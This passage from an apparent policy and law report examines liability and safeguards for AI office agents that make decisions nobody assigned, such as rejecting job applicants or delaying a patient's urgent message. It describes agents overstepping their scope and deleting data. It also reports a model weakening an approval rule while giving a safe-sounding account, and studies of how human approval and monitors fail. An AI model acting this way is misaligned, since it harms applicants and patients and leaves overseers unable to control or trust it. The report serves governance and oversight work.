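The developer here is the firm that built and sells the agent, though it may have licensed the model from another company. The patient has no contract with the developer, but that has not barred a claim since *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which New York's highest court held that a car maker could owe a duty to people other than its immediate buyer. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

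To establish breach, the patient would ask why the product moved strangers' mail without checking with anyone, and whether the developer had tested it on a mailbox where delay could be dangerous. Some developers say publicly that they train their models to pause when an instruction is unclear, so the developer would find it hard to argue that nobody knew how to do this. Ayres and Balkin (2024) want courts to hold organisations to reasonable care in designing and training AI systems, and in deciding whether to use them.

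The developer would reply that the clinic connected the patients' mailbox later and ignored the folder. Yao expects tort law to be hard to apply to the long, branching and partly opaque chains of events that agents produce. In California, where defendants can no longer use the AI's autonomy as a defense, Baker McKenzie expects arguments about defective components and missing warnings to become important.

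The same rule on economic loss applies when an applicant sues the developer. Ramakrishnan calls situations like this "remedial black holes" and gives the example of a sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Current doctrine treats the developer much like a stock trader whose escaped parrot says something plausible about the market. The trader owes nothing to a listener who buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money.

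Ramakrishnan proposes that developers owe a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Rejecting a job applicant is usually neither, but Ramakrishnan would also consider borrowing from other bodies of law, and a court that accepted this approach might borrow from discrimination law. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) gives some support for a wider duty. In that case, New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligent supervision of an employee, because the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. By analogy, a developer that knew its agents sometimes rejected people without being asked to would be in a weaker position than one that had no reason to suspect it.

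### How broadly to describe the event

If a court did recognise a duty to the applicant, the case might depend on which of two accurate descriptions of the event it adopted. The employer's lawyer would say that an agent told to book interviews decided a carer was unsuitable because of a blank year in her CV and rejected her the same afternoon, which hardly anyone could have foreseen. The applicant's lawyer would describe the event more broadly, as a general agent with a full jobs mailbox and permission to send mail starting to screen applicants. Many people could have foreseen that by late 2026.

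Abungu expects this dispute to recur in claims about AI agents, and finds that the answer depends on the stage of the case. When deciding breach, courts mostly use the broader description. If two people drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers, both were equally negligent because they created the same risk. When deciding proximate cause, courts look more closely at the particular injury, and a claim can fail because the harm came about in an unexpected way.

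The states differ most on duty. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin don't consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, but courts in most other states do. Because the judge decides duty, describing the foreseeable harm too narrowly can end a claim before a jury hears it. For personal injuries, Abungu wants judges to accept that autonomous agents may foreseeably hurt people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, and to leave the details to the jury.

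The main objection is that if nobody can predict what an agent will do, nobody can know which precautions would be enough. Abungu replies that developers caused the unpredictability by choosing model designs that perform well but are hard to interpret. This is a fair point, but a developer could answer that a more predictable system would have been much less useful. In the jobs case, the employer and the developer can see from the agent's behaviour whether it asks before it writes to strangers, without understanding how the model works internally.

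It is sensible to choose the description that a careful person could have used to decide what to do. Nobody could have acted on the detailed description beforehand, and "software may cause harm" is too vague to suggest any precaution. But someone who knows that an agent with access to a jobs mailbox may reject applicants can switch off its permission to send mail. Jurors are supposed to judge by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, so the date matters here, as it does for moral blame.

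### What a confirmation step is worth

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away, Judge Learned Hand expressed breach as a comparison of costs. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in every 200 runs of an agent on a jobs mailbox leads to an unlawful screening, and that each unlawful screening costs 60,000 dollars. The expected loss is 300 dollars per run. Having the agent show the manager each message and wait for approval before sending it might take 4 dollars' worth of the manager's time per run. Even if managers caught only one unlawful screening in ten, this step would prevent an average of 30 dollars in losses per run. If they caught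 all of them, the step would be worth its cost as long as unlawful screenings occurred in more than 1 run in 15,000.

If the developer's customers carry out 10,000 such runs a year, 50 of them will lead to unlawful screenings, with a total loss of $3 million. Confirming every run would cost $40,000.

But the developer may not be able to tell in advance which runs will involve job applications. Requiring confirmation for all 2 million runs its customers make in a year would cost 8 million dollars, more than the loss the step could prevent. The formula would then support a narrower requirement, such as confirmation only when the agent is about to write to more than 20 people outside the firm.

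Nobody has measured how often office agents screen people unlawfully, so in a real case the parties would argue about the value of P in the formula. A developer could measure this rate, but the result might help claimants prove that the developer had been careless. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and considers this a reason to have regulation as well as lawsuits.

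The formula also includes the whole loss, no matter who bears it, while a firm may count only what it expects to pay. If only 1 unlawful screening in 100 led to a successful claim, the developer's customers would together pay about 30,000 dollars a year, and omitting the 40,000-dollar precaution would save money. Such a low rate is quite likely where most victims never find out that software rejected them. 60,000 dollars may also be a poor measure of the harm of losing a job for a reason the law forbids. Even a clear failure under the formula would prove only breach, and the applicant would still have no duty of care to rely on.

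### Defective design and missing warnings

Product liability in American law depends on whether a product was defective. A product can be defective because it departs from its intended design (a manufacturing defect), because the design itself is defective, or because its instructions or warnings are inadequate. Whether an AI agent counts as a product is unsettled. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. A federal court in Florida allowed product claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

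A patient who alleges a defective design would usually have to point to a reasonable alternative, such as a version of the agent that always asks before postponing mail from outsiders. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law uses a test for designs that weighs risk against utility, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. The argument would therefore be much like the one about the confirmation step.

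The patient could also claim that the developer failed to warn the clinic. A general notice that the agent makes mistakes would probably be inadequate, because a clinic would expect clerical errors such as misfiled invoices. It would be more useful to warn that an agent with permission to move mail may start judging which messages can wait. The patient would still have to show that the clinic would have acted on such a warning.

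Claimants have an easier case with a manufacturing defect, because the maker is liable even if it took every care. Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. This might help claimants where a model had learned from poor data to treat career gaps as a sign of unsuitability. The argument fits drift itself less well, because an agent's tendency to fill gaps in its instructions seems to be more a matter of design.

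Under any of these theories, claimants may have to pay for experts who understand the system, and many such experts have ties to the industry. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a claimant reach a jury by showing only that the agent had clearly malfunctioned. This builds on an old rule that some accidents are themselves evidence of carelessness. Behaviour would count as a clear malfunction if it would have been seriously unlawful in a human, or if it violated a clear safety expectation. Postponing a message about chest pain seems to qualify, but refusing one applicant does not seem to, because a single refusal looks the same whether or not it was lawful.

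### The EU's new product liability rules

In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, even if customers only use it online. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to older products. A substantial modification after that date, including one made through a software update, can bring an older agent under the new rules. Nannini and colleagues list the directive among the laws that agent providers have to comply with alongside the AI Act.

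Liability under the directive does not require fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires, and a court must take the product's reasonably foreseeable use into account. That can include misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The provider's description of its product therefore matters less here than it does for classification under the AI Act. If clinics can be expected to connect a mail agent to patients' messages, a sentence in the manual advising against it will not necessarily protect the firm that built the agent.

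The directive's recitals come close to describing drift when they state that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm the behaviour causes. The manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict it. This defence is becoming difficult to use for agents that exceed their tasks, because researchers have published tests for that behaviour.

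The patient's claim is mainly against the manufacturer, which includes a firm that develops a product for its own use. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. A clinic that only uses the agent is not a manufacturer, but it can be liable as one if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control. Otherwise, the patient would have to sue the clinic under national law.

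The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
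- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only needs to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption. These rules could help a patient whose message the agent misfiled, because the records that would explain the error belong to the clinic and the developer.

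The refused applicants receive no compensation under the directive, because it covers only certain kinds of damage. The table assumes that a defect in the agent caused each loss.

| Loss | Covered by the directive |
|---|---|
| Heart damage after the clinic's agent delayed a message | Yes, as personal injury |
| An anxiety disorder that a doctor diagnoses after the delay | Yes, as medically recognised harm to mental health |
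| Family photos stored with the retailer and deleted when its agent closed the account | Yes, as destroyed data not used for professional purposes |
| A shopping account or an unpaid refund | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A lost chance of an interview or a job | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The discrimination itself | No, but other laws may provide compensation |

An applicant who became clinically depressed after the refusal could try to claim for personal injury. She would have to show that a defect in the agent caused her depression, which could be difficult because a fair refusal might have caused it too.

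Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses that deadline, claimants generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, such as the firm that sold the agent. The country's courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have done more for applicants. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault easier to prove under national law, and gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. For an office agent outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.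 The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year. Applicants in the EU can still seek compensation for a breach of the GDPR, including for non-financial harm, and can bring claims under national discrimination law.

### Whether liability should require fault

Under negligence law, the victim gets no compensation if everyone took reasonable care, as in the version of the jobs case where careful testing missed a fault in the approval step. Under strict liability, the developer or deployer would pay anyway, which is attractive when the victim had no say in the use of the AI. Herbosch distinguishes a driver who chooses to use a self-driving car from a patient who is unknowingly exposed to AI by a hospital. The people affected in all three office cases are like the patient.

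Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with the changes described above. He objects that under general strict liability, a developer would have to pay if its model taught programming so well that a student learned to steal cryptocurrency. This is a good objection to strict liability for misuse, but it doesn't apply to an agent that drifts, because nobody has misused it. Ramakrishnan also argues that AI models benefit many people who never pay the developer, so developers might hold back useful functions if they had to pay for all the harm. That seems less of a worry for an office agent, since the employer that subscribes to it receives most of the benefit.

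*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) rejects a single rule for AI and would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or legislation, depending on the application and the type of harm. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) offers a way to decide when a business should pay without proof of fault, based on what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Logue would not apply this liability to AI financial advisers, because the remaining risk is that the whole market falls, which the business can't control or insure against.

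Injuries from the clinic's mail agent look more suitable, because the developer can reduce the risk. But they may still be difficult to insure, because an update that makes a widely used agent more willing to act without asking could cause the same problem at thousands of clinics on the same weekend. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* adds that the usual case for strict liability ignores how much expanding liability would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance.

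Another approach, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed, is to hold liable whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In the jobs case, that could be either firm, since the developer sets the default for outgoing mail and the employer can change it. The developer may therefore have to pay if the default was unsafe, and the employer if it overrode a safe one. If the agent drifts despite safe settings, the developer would still be liable, because only the developer can retrain or redesign it.

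Working this out in court takes time and evidence, but joint and several liability lets the victim collect without waiting for it. Suppose a patient loses 500,000 dollars, and the court holds the developer 60% responsible and the clinic 40%. She can collect the full amount from the developer, which must then try to recover 200,000 dollars from the clinic. The EU directive applies this rule when it makes several businesses liable for the same damage, but many American states have limited or abolished the rule. It can be unfair to a solvent developer when a careless clinic can't pay its share. But the patient had no way to judge either firm's finances, while the developer could have asked the clinic for proof of insurance.

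None of these changes to the fault rules would help the refused applicant much. Under strict liability, she wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but tort law mostly doesn't compensate her kind of loss.

### What contracts and insurance can shift

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. If the employer has to pay an applicant 60,000 dollars under discrimination law, an indemnity in its contract may require the developer to reimburse it. But the contract may cap the developer's liability at a year's subscription fees. If those fees are 6,000 dollars, the employer bears the other 54,000. An indemnity could also require the employer to repay the developer for claims arising from uses that the terms prohibit. Either firm could therefore have to pay for a decision nobody assigned to the agent, even if the other firm could have prevented it.

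The applicant never signed that contract, so it can't remove her claim. She can sue the employer for the full amount whatever the developer has promised, and the two firms can work out afterwards what they owe each other. The EU directive expressly bars manufacturers from excluding or limiting their liability to an injured person by contract. A retailer's customers usually do accept its terms when they open an account, but consumer law may make an unfair exclusion unenforceable.

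Insurance also moves the cost without changing who is liable. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) point out in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that several existing types of policy cover AI-related liability "silently", meaning without mentioning AI. A patient's injury might fall under the clinic's malpractice policy, and a discrimination claim under the employer's employment-practices policy. General liability policies mainly cover physical injury and property damage, so they would do little for an employer sued by a job applicant.

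Some insurers want to exclude these risks, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies. Whether the exclusion applies to an office agent would depend on its wording and on what the agent did. Abraham and Sharkey expect policies that expressly cover AI to fill such gaps, as happened with cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. An employer may struggle to buy the right cover for decisions it doesn't know its agent is making, and could discover that it isn't covered only when the insurer rejects its claim.

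An insurance exclusion can leave a court judgment largely unpaid, even though the judgment still stands. If a small clinic owes a patient 500,000 dollars and its insurer refuses to pay, the clinic may go bankrupt before she receives much of it. She would then need to find another defendant who can pay.

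## Setting limits on what an agent may decide

Organisations can prevent many undesignated decisions by setting an agent's scope. A patient who can't collect damages from a bankrupt clinic would have been better off if its mail agent had been unable to postpone her message. Scope has four levels. The stated purpose is the work the agent is meant to do, such as booking interviews. The permitted data and tools might be a jobs mailbox, a calendar and an email account. The permitted actions are what the agent may do with them, such as sending mail. The permitted effects are what may happen to people as a result. For example, the agent may be allowed to give an applicant an interview time but not to take away her chance of an interview.

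Tool permissions alone can't separate the harmless version of the jobs case from the harmful one. An agent that can read and send email can book 12 interviews or refuse 228 people. In Nannini and colleagues' list of a recruitment agent's typical work, the same email and calendar connections are used to schedule interviews and to draft rejections. Limiting actions helps only a little, because sending an invitation and sending a refusal are both sending an email. At the clinic, the agent files a newsletter and a message about chest pain with the same command. These actions differ in how they affect the person at the other end, so somebody has to set limits on those effects too.

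### What the model developers forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict high-stakes decisions in their terms of use. Since 20 November, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have prohibited "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". This covers any step that materially affects someone's rights, safety or access to essential services, in areas such as employment, housing, credit and medicine. A year earlier, the policies referred to high-stakes "decisions". "Actions" better fits an agent that drifts into a decision nobody assigned to it, because an employer can more easily dispute that its agent made a decision than that it sent 228 emails.

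Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't let customers automate decisions with a "material detrimental impact" on someone's rights unless a person supervises them. The ban applies to high-risk areas such as employment and healthcare.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most specific. It covers "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" and setting triage priority, so it applies to both the jobs inbox and the clinic. Before anyone acts on the model's recommendation, a person with training or experience in the field must review it and have the authority to change it. The applicant or patient must also learn that AI was involved. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* had limited these duties to output that reaches consumers. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*.

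Anthropic exempts work that only carries out a decision a person has already made, which would include sending refusals to applicants a recruiter had decided to reject. It also exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. Its eleven high-risk areas don't include ordinary shop accounts, so they don't seem to cover the retailer's support agent. OpenAI's wording might cover the retailer, because it also mentions "other consequential interests".

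A firm can break these rules without knowing it, as the employer in the jobs case has done by Friday evening. A clause in the terms doesn't stop an agent from sending an email, but it can help settle who is responsible. Anthropic, for example, makes users responsible for whatever their agents do through tools. Excluding a use can also affect who counts as the provider under the AI Act.

### Asking first, or being unable to act

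A developer can train a model to stop and ask, and an employer can tell it to. This works some of the time. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), on the most complex tasks Anthropic's coding agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. When it stopped, 35% of the time it was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

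How an agent reads a vague instruction also matters. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent deleted copies on a shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic now has an automated check that treats everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. Under that rule, an agent told to "clear the jobs inbox" would need the user's approval before rejecting any applicant.

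Instructions can still fail. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a prompt makes a bad sequence of steps less likely but doesn't block the action if the model proposes it anyway. An agent can also lose an instruction partway through a long job, as Summer Yue's did when it began deleting her email.

A firmer limit is least privilege, an old rule in computer security that gives a program only the access its task requires. Nannini and colleagues want software outside the model to enforce these limits, so that the model's reasoning can't override them. The rule is hard to apply in the jobs case because the legitimate task requires nearly all the access that the harmful one does. An employer that removes the agent's permission to send mail prevents the refusals, but then has to send the invitations itself.

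One compromise is a draft-only mode, in which the agent writes the messages and a person sends them. On Monday the manager would find 12 draft invitations and 228 draft refusals, and would at least learn that the agent had made a selection. But the manager might still send all 240 without reviewing them. The mode also doesn't stop the agent from making decisions that need no message, such as moving a patient's email to a folder or archiving an application.

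### How much human approval is worth

The most common safeguard is to ask a person to approve each consequential step, but the evidence for it is poor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work, and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

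Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than someone responsible for a real mailbox. But neither point easily explains the drop from 17% to 5%, and a manager who has to approve 240 emails one at a time would be in much the same state as the testers by the time they reached the carer's refusal.

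Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user couldn't have made an informed choice.

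Reviewers should pay more attention to each request when they receive fewer of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to its reviewer with one that refers five hundred, whose reviewer is likely to miss a harmful request somewhere after the three-hundredth routine one. But a system that asks too rarely lets harmful actions through without review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Microsoft's approach of referring only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Amazon's agent platform can also hand control back to the person, who can then change the proposed action or add information instead of only answering yes or no.

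The information shown in the prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

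The researchers had 80 volunteers review requests like this one, half of them unsafe, using four versions of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next step | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the step | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
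| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be chance, since only 20 people used each screen. Even with the best screen, reviewers who knew their job was to look for unsafe requests approved nearly a quarter of them. For the jobs inbox, a prompt that asks whether to send 228 emails is probably much worse than one that states that 228 people will no longer be considered and nobody has read their applications.

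Asking before the work starts may be better still. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent shows them, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A manager might well object to a plan that included "choose the best 12 and refuse the rest".

None of this tests whether reviewers can judge a selection of people, which is harder than spotting a dangerous command. In a European Commission experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one programmed to be fair. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. *BiasLab* (2026) cites another study in which people chose equally from the racial groups without AI, but up to 90% of the time chose the candidates that a racially biased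 system favoured.

There is some evidence, however, that review can correct part of a system's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scores recruiting for gender fairness, with higher scores being fairer. A system's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, while the candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without the recommendations scored slightly higher, at 0.813. The correction may depend on recruiters doing their normal work and being able to look for other candidates, which the manager who sees only a list of 12 names can't do.

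Practice may not make people better at overseeing agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears away the skills that oversight needs. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. A recruiter who has approved an agent's shortlists for two years without reading the applications has probably become worse at reading them.

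An employer can test whether its reviewers actually check the agent's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and planting errors that the software intercepts before they do any harm. The employer could put a clearly excellent applicant among the proposed refusals and see whether the manager notices. If the manager approves the refusal in two seconds, the agent is in practice deciding alone, regardless of company policy.

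### Rules that look at the whole sequence

The file of invoice rows shows why checking each step separately isn't enough, whether a person or a program does it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* develops this point into a general method. Reading a customer database is harmless, and so is emailing someone outside the firm, but an agent that does the first and then the second may have leaked the data. Kaptein and colleagues therefore want software outside the agent, which they call a policy engine, to examine every proposed step in light of what the agent has already done.

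They define each rule as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner. P is the path, which is every step the agent has taken on this task, and s\* is the step it now proposes. Σ is a record that the organisation's agents share, which holds facts that no single agent's path contains. The result is the probability that the proposed step would break the rule.

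Suppose the rule is that nobody may receive a refusal until a recruiter has decided on their application. The office agent proposes to email the carer a refusal on Friday, when the record contains no decision, and the function returns 1. If a recruiter reads her application on Monday and turns her down, the function then returns 0 for the same email. An ordinary permission would give the same answer on both days, because it uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

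The engine combines the results of all its rules:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Depending on how likely a step is to break at least one rule, the engine lets it through, pauses the agent to add guidance or ask a person, or ends the task. The engine must give the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can later reproduce any decision. This excludes rules that use another language model to judge the step, though the agent may consult one as one of its own steps.

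Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence that the sequence of an agent's steps matters. They built a monitor that tracks which files came from which, and tested it on 80 violations that were visible only from that sequence. The monitor caught 69 of them, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record of earlier steps.

An engine that blocks every step prevents all violations but also all useful work, so Kaptein and colleagues propose that an organisation set a limit on expected violations and get as much done as it can within that limit. They expect the checks to add little computing time, because that time grows only in proportion to the number of rules and a language model takes far longer to run, but they have not measured it. Hossain and colleagues measured a median of 24 milliseconds per check for their own monitor. In 120 attacks, it cut one small model's unauthorised actions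 from 52 to 6 and another's from 58 to 7. Out of 120 harmless tasks, the first model completed 100 with the monitor and 104 without it, and the second completed 106 and 110. When part of the record was missing, the models completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks. The attacks consisted of planted instructions, so the monitor might do better or worse against drift.

The engine has other drawbacks that are easier to overlook. If twenty rules each give a step a 5% chance of a violation, the combined chance is 64%, so the engine may block a step that no single rule would have stopped. If the engine breaks down, every agent that depends on it should stop too. Its log also fills up with the data it protects, here 240 CVs. The probabilities are mostly guesses so far, because nobody has enough labelled records to check them against. Kaptein and Khan are both affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing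 such an engine, and they acknowledge that for this reason it treats its scores as measures of severity.

### Identity, delegation and ownership

A policy engine needs a way to identify which agent is acting and for whom. An agent identifier gives each agent its own name in the logs, so that its emails don't appear under the manager's account. Authenticated delegation adds a credential, usually cryptographically signed, that proves who gave the agent its authority, for which task and for how long. With both, the employer could tell the carer which agent refused her and who had set it to work. Neither would have prevented the refusal, because a credential to handle the jobs mailbox would also cover refusing people.

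Kaptein and colleagues propose registering each agent's purpose, tools and owner, along with a short code computed from the agent's full definition. The code changes if anyone edits the agent's instructions or connects a new tool, and the agent then can't start until someone registers it again. At the clinic, whoever connected the patients' mailbox would have had to state the agent's current purpose. The check would not detect a change in the mail the agent receives, such as patients starting to write to the invoices address.

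Limits also have to apply to subagents. Anthropic explains that a subagent receives the main agent's request where a user's instruction would normally be, so any task it gets looks fully authorised. The company's automated check therefore examines the request when the main agent hands it over, while it is still recognisable as the agent's own idea. Information also has to be passed back, though Kaptein and colleagues leave open how much. In the jobs case, it would have to show that the 12 names came from a subagent, not a recruiter.

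Each agent should also have a named owner, who answers its questions, receives complaints about it and can switch it off. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* includes a rule that an agent without an owner can't run. The rule works only while the recorded owner is correct. Scheduled agents can keep running after the people who set them up have left, so an agent's registration should lapse when its owner leaves. An owner who can't change the agent's permissions, or who has fifty agents to look after, has little control over it and mainly takes the blame.

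### A policy for the jobs inbox

An employer could write the following policy for its office agent, covering all four levels of scope.

- The agent arranges interviews with people whom a recruiter has chosen. Its owner is the head of recruitment.
- It may read the jobs mailbox and the interviewers' calendars, and nothing else.
- It may send every applicant the standard acknowledgement. It may invite only people on a list that a recruiter has entered under their own login, and it saves all other messages as drafts.
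- If there are more applicants than slots and no list, it asks the owner what to do. Until she replies, it may only read and acknowledge applications.
- It may not refuse, archive or delete an application until a recruiter has recorded a decision on that person.
- No applicant may lose the chance of an interview through anything the agent does or leaves undone. After each run, the owner receives the names of everyone still waiting for a decision.
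- Subagents have the same limits, and whatever they do counts as the agent's own act.

On Friday afternoon the manager types the usual instruction, and the agent tries the steps that led to the refusals.

| Proposed step | Tool permissions alone | The policy |
|---|---|---|
| Read 240 applications | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the calendar and find 12 slots | Allowed | Allowed; the engine notes that nobody has made the choice |
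| Ask a subagent for 12 strong candidates | Allowed | Blocked until the owner replies |
| Send 240 standard acknowledgements | Allowed | Allowed |
| Invite 12 people | Allowed | Blocked, because no recruiter has listed them |
| Refuse 228 people | Allowed | Blocked, because no recruiter has decided on them |
| Archive all the applications | Allowed | Blocked for the same reason |
| Ask the owner how to choose | Allowed | Allowed, and the agent waits |

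The engine stops the harmful path at the subagent. If the agent had ranked the applicants itself, the engine might not have detected it, because a model can compare 240 people in a single step. The engine would still have blocked the invitations, because it only has to compare the names on them with the recruiter's list and doesn't need to understand how the agent chose them. These limits delay the employer's work, and if the head of recruitment doesn't look at her messages before Monday, some of next week's slots will probably stay empty.

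The policy also blocks harmless actions. Suppose an applicant writes that she has taken another job and wants to withdraw. The agent tries to archive her application, but the engine stops it because no recruiter has recorded a decision, even though the applicant has made the decision herself. The employer could add an exception for withdrawals, but the agent would then have to judge which messages are withdrawals. It could wrongly archive the application of somebody who wrote that they "may have to pull out" if the interview is on Thursday.

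A more serious problem is that the policy can allow a harmful path. Suppose the head of recruitment replies on Monday morning and asks for a two-line summary of each application. The agent summarises the carer's application as "solid experience, twelve-month gap, not currently employed", and leaves out the sentence in her covering letter about her sick parent. The head of recruitment reads 240 summaries in an hour, enters 12 names under her own login, and records a refusal for everyone else. The engine finds a list, a decision on every applicant and a person who made it, so it lets all the emails go out. The agent has still materially influenced who gets an interview, and the carer may have missed out on one because of its summary. The employer could ban summaries, but then somebody would have to read all 240 applications, which it wanted to avoid. If it allows them, it can find the omission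 only by comparing some of the summaries with the original applications.

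## Detecting decisions nobody assigned

Limits on an agent's scope don't catch every decision nobody assigned. In the last version of the jobs case, every email passed the policy engine's checks, but the agent's summaries may have determined who got an interview. Many employers will have no policy engine. In either case, these decisions will be found only if a person or another program looks at what the agent did.

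### What a detector has to recognise

A detector needs to find three things together: the agent compares several people, it uses personal data to compare them, and they actually receive different outcomes as a result. Each of these is common and mostly harmless alone. A newsletter reaches thousands of people without comparing them. An agent that looks for a free hour in six calendars compares six people, but all six get the same meeting. A ranking in a note that nobody uses doesn't affect any applicant. The office agent had done all three by Friday evening.

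The clinic's case is harder to detect because its agent handles messages one at a time, so no single run has to contain a comparison. The unequal treatment shows only when somebody compares the messages the agent delayed with the ones it passed on. An office agent that fills its last slot from the thirty-first application also forms no view of the remaining 209 applicants, yet they lose just as much as if it had ranked them lower. A detector should therefore give more weight to unequal outcomes than to a visible ranking.

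A recruitment tool doing exactly what its employer bought it for would also show all three signs every day. A detector can therefore identify a consequential decision from the run alone, but it needs a register of which systems the firm has chosen for which decisions to tell whether that decision was undesignated.

### Where the signs appear

| Where to look | Jobs inbox | Retailer | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
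| Prompt | Almost nothing: an inbox and some slots | A target for refund losses | A standing instruction to keep mail in order |
| Plan | A step that picks or ranks people | A list of customers who cost too much | A rule about what can wait |
| Tool calls | 240 similar files opened, then 12 messages of one kind and 228 of another | One account-closing command, repeated | Messages from patients moved to different folders |
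| Pattern over weeks | Few people with career gaps ever get an interview | The same type of customer keeps losing accounts | The "next week" folder grows, and some patients wait longer |

A check that reads only the prompt misses the jobs case, because the same prompt would be harmless in a week with 12 applicants, and the agent learns the number only after it has started. A filter could flag every prompt that mentions job applications, but it would mostly flag requests for help with a CV. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged those conversations, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information.

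The agent's own report afterwards isn't reliable either. Bisconti and colleagues point out that a model can give a safe-sounding answer while weakening an approval rule, so their test judged only the files. An employer could check its mailbox the same way, by comparing a list of live applicants from Friday at noon with one from Monday. The 228 names would be missing from the second list whether the agent had rejected the applicants, archived them or let a subagent do it.

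### Checking one action at a time

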